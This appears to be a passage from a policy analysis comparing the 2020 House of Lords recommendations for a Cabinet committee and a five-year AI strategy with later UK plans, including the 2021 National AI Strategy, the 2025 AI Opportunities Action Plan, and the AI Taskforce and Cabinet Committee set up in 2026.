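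The government broke up DSIT in July 2026, less than three and a half years after creating it. An AI minister gained the right to attend Cabinet, which neither Dinenage nor Solloway had in 2020. The government also created an AI Taskforce to deliver the Prime Minister's AI plans, chaired by Vallance, by then a member of the Lords. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) said this would be the first time AI was at the very centre of government.

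That was an exaggeration. In 2023 Sunak had set up a taskforce on the most advanced AI models, whose chair reported directly to him and to the technology secretary. That taskforce is now the AI Security Institute. The new taskforce does have a wider job, and Vallance is well suited to it because he ran the office that served the 2021 committee. A unit that works for the Prime Minister also gets quicker answers from departments than the Office for AI could.

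However, it is still a unit and, like the Office for AI, cannot overrule a secretary of state. The break-up of DSIT probably made disputes between departments more likely, because it divided responsibilities that one minister had held. It also meant new budgets and reporting lines for officials who had already been through this in 2023. The July changes gave Hall much of what she had asked for in 2020, a stronger unit at the centre of government, but did not give the peers what they had asked for.

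### The AI Cabinet Committee

The Cabinet committee followed four months later, on 30 November 2026, when the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, announced an AI Cabinet Committee that he would chair himself (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He appeared that day before the House of Commons Liaison Committee, a group of MPs who chair other committees and regularly question the Prime Minister. The House of Lords Liaison Committee, which published the 2020 report, is a separate body.

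The two versions compare as follows:

| | Proposed in 2020 | Announced in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Not specified | The Prime Minister |
| Purpose | Strategic direction of AI policy, and the use of data and technology by national and local government | To unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely |
| First task | To commission and approve a five-year strategy | None announced |
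| Members | Not specified | None announced |

The government has gone further than the peers specified by making the Prime Minister the committee's chair. A committee under the Prime Minister can settle almost any dispute between departments, including one with the Treasury, and secretaries of state are more likely to attend in person. But the Prime Minister has very little time. The ministerial group on regulation stopped after two meetings, and a committee that seldom meets can delay decisions because departments wait for it.

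The 2026 committee's stated purpose is broader and much less precise than the terms of reference the peers proposed. It could cover everything they wanted or leave out councils' use of data altogether. The announcement mentions councils only as organisations to protect. They are to share £500 million from the Budget with schools, hospitals and testing of the most advanced AI models. Kind complained in 2020 about councils' use of AI, and nothing announced so far deals with that complaint.

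The reasons for the two committees also differed. In 2020 the peers feared that the country would miss its opportunities and that public bodies would misuse data. Burnham was responding to faster and more dangerous changes. In an exchange published by Byrne (*Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026), he read the MPs parts of a letter from the AI Security Institute. The institute believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Companies were already using AI to build their next models. Burnham added that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

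He attributed his intervention to the institute's advice and to conversations with other leaders and with AI companies, some of which had told him that government needed to act. Liam Byrne, the MP who questioned him, saw similarities with a report on AI safety that his own Commons committee had published two weeks earlier. The peers had been right to recommend a Cabinet committee six years before, but the government seems to have reached the idea independently. The Prime Minister's Office did not mention the 2020 Lords report in its announcement, and there is no sign that the report influenced the decision.

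The committee could make the AI Taskforce more effective. Vallance's staff could prepare proposals, ministers on the committee could decide on them, and the staff could then check that departments had carried them out. The government has not said whether the two will work together this way.

There is already a dispute of the kind a committee is meant to settle, over whether government services should follow the stricter security rules that a bill now before Parliament would impose on essential services such as energy and water. Ministers have promised only to review the question. Departments would have to pay for compliance out of their own budgets, which gives some of them a reason to resist. Burnham thinks a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions was probably carried out with the help of AI, and he has asked the Cabinet Secretary, the most senior civil servant, to commission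 a review of every department's defences.

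## The proposed five-year strategy and the plans that governments published

### Paragraph 73

In paragraph 73 of the 2020 report, the peers recommended that the proposed Cabinet committee's first task be to commission and approve a five-year strategy for AI. They wanted the strategy to cover whether the existing bodies and their remits were sufficient, and what would help the public benefit from AI and avoid being exploited by it.

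At the October hearing, Lord Clement-Jones asked the minister Amanda Solloway whether the government was where it wanted to be on its AI strategy, and what its priorities were for the next one, three and five years. In the answer recorded by the House of Lords Liaison Committee, Solloway said "There are lots of strategies" and named a 2018 deal worth £1 billion between government, industry and universities, a data strategy and a road map for research. A review of foreign and defence policy, a digital strategy and an AI strategy from the national research funder were still to come.

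She did not divide any of this into one-, three- and five-year periods, although the committee had published the question in advance. Nor did she say which plan would take priority if two competed for the same money. The peers wanted a single strategy, approved by ministers who could make that choice. Baroness Rock had reminded the morning's witnesses that the 2018 inquiry had already asked for "a very clear road map for success".

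Michael Wooldridge gave the best argument for a strategy that covers a long period. When the House of Lords Liaison Committee asked him for one recommendation, he said that AI was "a long-term project", not one of a year or 18 months. Training researchers and building up university departments takes longer than most ministers stay in their jobs. But Wooldridge thought the country was already on the right course and should keep to it, and a new strategy might either help it do so or disrupt it.

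### The AI Council's Roadmap and the government's reply

The UK AI Council made a similar request in January 2021 in its *AI Roadmap*, which contains 16 recommendations based on the views of its members and more than 100 other experts. The council accepted that the government could not carry them all out at once, and called for a national AI strategy to set priorities and a timetable. Germany had already committed €3.1 billion to its AI plan up to 2025, and France had committed €1.5 billion to its own up to 2022. Scotland had begun work on its own strategy.

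The council looked further ahead than the peers, calling for larger investment "for a decade and beyond" and planning for the next 10 to 50 years. It was also more specific about preparing society, proposing that everyone should become literate in AI and data, with an online academy for teachers, pupils and adults. Clement-Jones later told the Lords that the Roadmap had recommended the same as his own report. The Roadmap did recommend a strategy, but none of its 16 recommendations mentions the Cabinet committee that the peers had proposed.

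The Roadmap therefore allowed ministers to accept a strategy without the proposed Cabinet committee. In its reply of February 2021, DCMS said only that it was considering a strategy, and did not mention a five-year period or a review of the existing bodies. Elsewhere in the reply, it said that the government was considering the future functions of one of those bodies, the CDEI, but this was separate from any strategy.

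In *UK Government non-committal on Select Committee's recommendations regarding AI strategy*, the law firm Slaughter and May found the tone of the government's reply positive but noted that it mostly pointed to existing initiatives. The firm was right about the reply, though the government did publish a strategy seven months later.

### The National AI Strategy of 2021

The UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021), published on 22 September, was a ten-year plan, twice as long as the peers had requested. It had three parts:

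- The government would invest in what AI depends on, chiefly skilled people, data, computing power and finance.
- It would help every region and industry to use AI.
- It would regulate AI in a way that encouraged innovation and protected the public.

The government set aims for ten years but scheduled actions only for the first. It sorted the actions into the next three months, the next 6 to 12 months, and "12 months and beyond". The actions in the last group, which included a review of semiconductor supply chains and work with the security services on preventing catastrophic risks from AI, had no firm dates.

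Kwasi Kwarteng, the business secretary, and Nadine Dorries, the culture secretary, signed the forewords. Dorries had been in her post for a week, and both left those jobs within a year. The government expected the National Science and Technology Council, Johnson's new Cabinet committee, to help identify the technologies the country needed, but made the Office for AI responsible for delivering the strategy.

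The government also promised to publish numerical indicators of progress at regular intervals, and expected the AI Council to hold it to account. This was weak oversight, because the officials responsible for the strategy also served as the council's secretariat. The government did not ask whether these were the right bodies for the job, which was the first thing the peers had wanted a strategy to consider.

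### The Lords debate of May 2022

When the Lords debated the 2020 report, Clement-Jones called the strategy's objectives "absolutely spot on" and thanked the Office for AI for its work, but he criticised the government's approach to enforcement (Parallel Parliament, 2022). He saw no mechanism for making departments and councils comply with the government's standards for automated decisions and openness about algorithms. He also said that there was little sign of a public register and that the Home Office appeared to be "still a law unto itself". He still wanted a mechanism for coordination and compliance at the highest level of government.

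Lord Parkinson of Whitley Bay, the arts minister, replied for the government. According to Parallel Parliament's *AI in the UK (Liaison Committee Report)* (2022), he repeated the strategy's three objectives and promised an update in a forthcoming action plan. He said the government was looking at how to coordinate regulators. He did not mention a Cabinet committee or say who would make departments comply.

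Clement-Jones thought Parkinson had handled a "tricky cross-departmental" subject elegantly, but said that members nearly always wanted "stronger meat". He also hoped the minister had enjoyed having to brief himself. Because several departments shared responsibility for AI, Parkinson, an arts minister, had to answer for subjects ranging from data trusts to autonomous weapons.

### The action plan and the end of the strategy's overseers

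The promised update came out on 18 July 2022, 11 days after Boris Johnson announced his resignation. The UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2022), subtitled "AI Action Plan", mainly lists what departments were doing. For example, the tax authority had begun work on its own AI strategy, and the Rural Payments Agency was updating a map that uses AI to identify crops from satellite data.

The list shows that many departments were busy, but it is hard to tell whether the strategy was working. In 2021 the government had promised indicators, and ten months later it was still "committed to developing appropriate metrics". Tom Rodden, the chief scientific adviser at DCMS, had said that the action plan would also include the level of investment in AI. The plan gave a total for past spending, over £2.3 billion since 2014, and sums for individual programmes, but no budget for the years ahead.

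The government said it was still in the early stages of a ten-year plan and promised to update the document every year, but the 2022 edition was the only one. Within another two years, the AI Council and the Office for AI no longer existed, and the CDEI had been renamed and become a unit of DSIT. Ministers had changed most of the bodies that the peers wanted them to review, but had not published the review.

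Dame Wendy Hall, a former member of the AI Council, told MPs on the Business and Trade Committee in April 2026 that without the council she could see no independent advice reaching the government.

### The AI Opportunities Action Plan of 2025

Keir Starmer's government commissioned a new plan from Matt Clifford, a technology investor, within days of the July 2024 election. The government published his 50 recommendations in DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* on 13 January 2025. In a foreword, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, called them "unapologetic in their ambition".

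The government published its response, DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), the same day. It answered each recommendation, agreed with nearly all of them and gave most a delivery date, ranging from the end of 2024 to the financial year 2030/31. The largest commitment was to expand publicly owned computing power for AI at least twentyfold by 2030. A new unit in the department would track progress and report to the technology secretary.

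This was a clear improvement on the 2021 strategy, because anyone could check whether the government had met a deadline. In a January 2026 progress report on DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, the government said it had met its commitments on 38 of the 50 actions. It also set up a public dashboard.

However, 38 is the number of promises kept, and some of the promises were modest. Clifford had recommended that the government quickly identify at least five valuable public data sets for AI researchers. The department agreed, but promised only to "explore how it will take forward" the idea and publish details by summer 2025, which it could do without releasing any data.

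Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge and another former member of the AI Council, told the Business and Trade Committee that the plan was welcome but "minimal". He estimated that the promised computing power was only about three times what normal improvements in processors would have brought. He also thought the government listened too much to companies selling AI and too little to the small firms and public services that might use it. He gave the example of planning officers in South Cambridgeshire, who were building their own AI tools with two universities for about £20,000. Four months later, they heard an announcement that Google would solve planning across the country.

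Clifford's plan focused mainly on economic growth, so it covered only part of what the peers had asked for. He recommended more support for the body now called the AI Security Institute and more AI expertise for regulators, but did not review the whole range of public bodies. Most of his proposals for preparing people were about education and skills for work.

In December 2025, an MP asked what the government was doing to create a "cross-department, nation-wide AI strategy" within 12 months. According to Westminster Brief, Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, replied by pointing to Clifford's plan and the response to it. He promised no new strategy and did not mention the 2021 strategy, which still had almost six years to run.

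### The position in December 2026

Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026. Ball (2026) wrote in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that Starmer had counted on AI to help the economy grow, while Burnham put the cost of living, regional power and social care first. That month, MPs asked Narayan about a newspaper report that Burnham's team was worried by "unfettered tech boosterism", according to UK Parliament. Saran (2026) reported in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* that peers soon put an urgent question to ministers about what would happen to AI funding and strategy after the break-up of the technology department.

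The Cabinet Office said on 24 July that the new AI Taskforce would direct and implement "the government's strategy on AI", but did not say which document this meant or what period it covered. The Prime Minister's Office did not mention a national AI strategy when it announced the AI Cabinet Committee on 30 November. It promised a National Cyber Action Plan for 9 December and details of international AI safety standards before the next G20 meeting, but both are narrower than the five-year strategy the peers proposed.

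The two main plans compare with the 2020 request as follows:

| | Requested in 2020 | National AI Strategy, 2021 | AI Opportunities Action Plan, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who commissioned it | A Cabinet committee | The government, after the AI Council called for it | The Starmer government, from Matt Clifford |
| Who approved it | The same committee | Two secretaries of state signed it | The Prime Minister endorsed it |
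| Period | Five years | Ten years, with detailed actions for about one | No single period; deadlines up to 2030/31 |
| Review of existing bodies | Yes | No | Partly: the safety institute and regulators |
| Preparing the public | Yes | Partly: skills and public trust | Partly: mainly education and skills |

### Whether a five-year plan suits AI

A five-year strategy approved in mid-2021 would have run until mid-2026. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the second year of that period, and by the end of it AI agents were doing long programming tasks on their own. In a January debate reprinted as Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), a minister told the Lords that nobody could be sure how AI would develop over the next five years, "perhaps even less than that".

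A detailed plan can also commit money to the wrong thing. Lawrence told the Business and Trade Committee that many people had expected innovation to come from those who could afford to train large models. He now expects more of it to come from combining existing models into agents, which almost anyone can do. If he is right, a target for computing power set in 2025 may matter less by 2030 than Clifford expected.

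On the other hand, much of what a government does about AI is slow whatever happens to the technology. A doctorate takes three or four years, and a supercomputer needs a site, a power supply and several budgets. Hall told the same MPs that "AI professors do not grow on trees". She also thought the priorities from her 2017 review of the industry (data, skills, adoption and leadership) were still right nine years later. Universities and colleges can plan for such work only if they know the money will continue.

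The sensible approach is to keep the aims and long-term funding fixed for several years and revise the rest often. The peers did not rule this out, since they never said the strategy should stay unchanged. The government tried something similar in 2021, with ten-year aims and an action plan to be updated annually. Some of the aims have lasted well. In the strategy, the government said it took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AI with broad human-level abilities that does not act as people intend. Burnham's warnings about losing control of AI concern much the same danger.

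The 2021 plan broke down because the yearly updates stopped after the ministers and officials responsible for them left. A Cabinet committee might have kept the updates going, since it could have required a report from each department every year. But a new Prime Minister could have abolished the committee, as Liz Truss did with the National Science and Technology Council, leaving no one responsible for the strategy.
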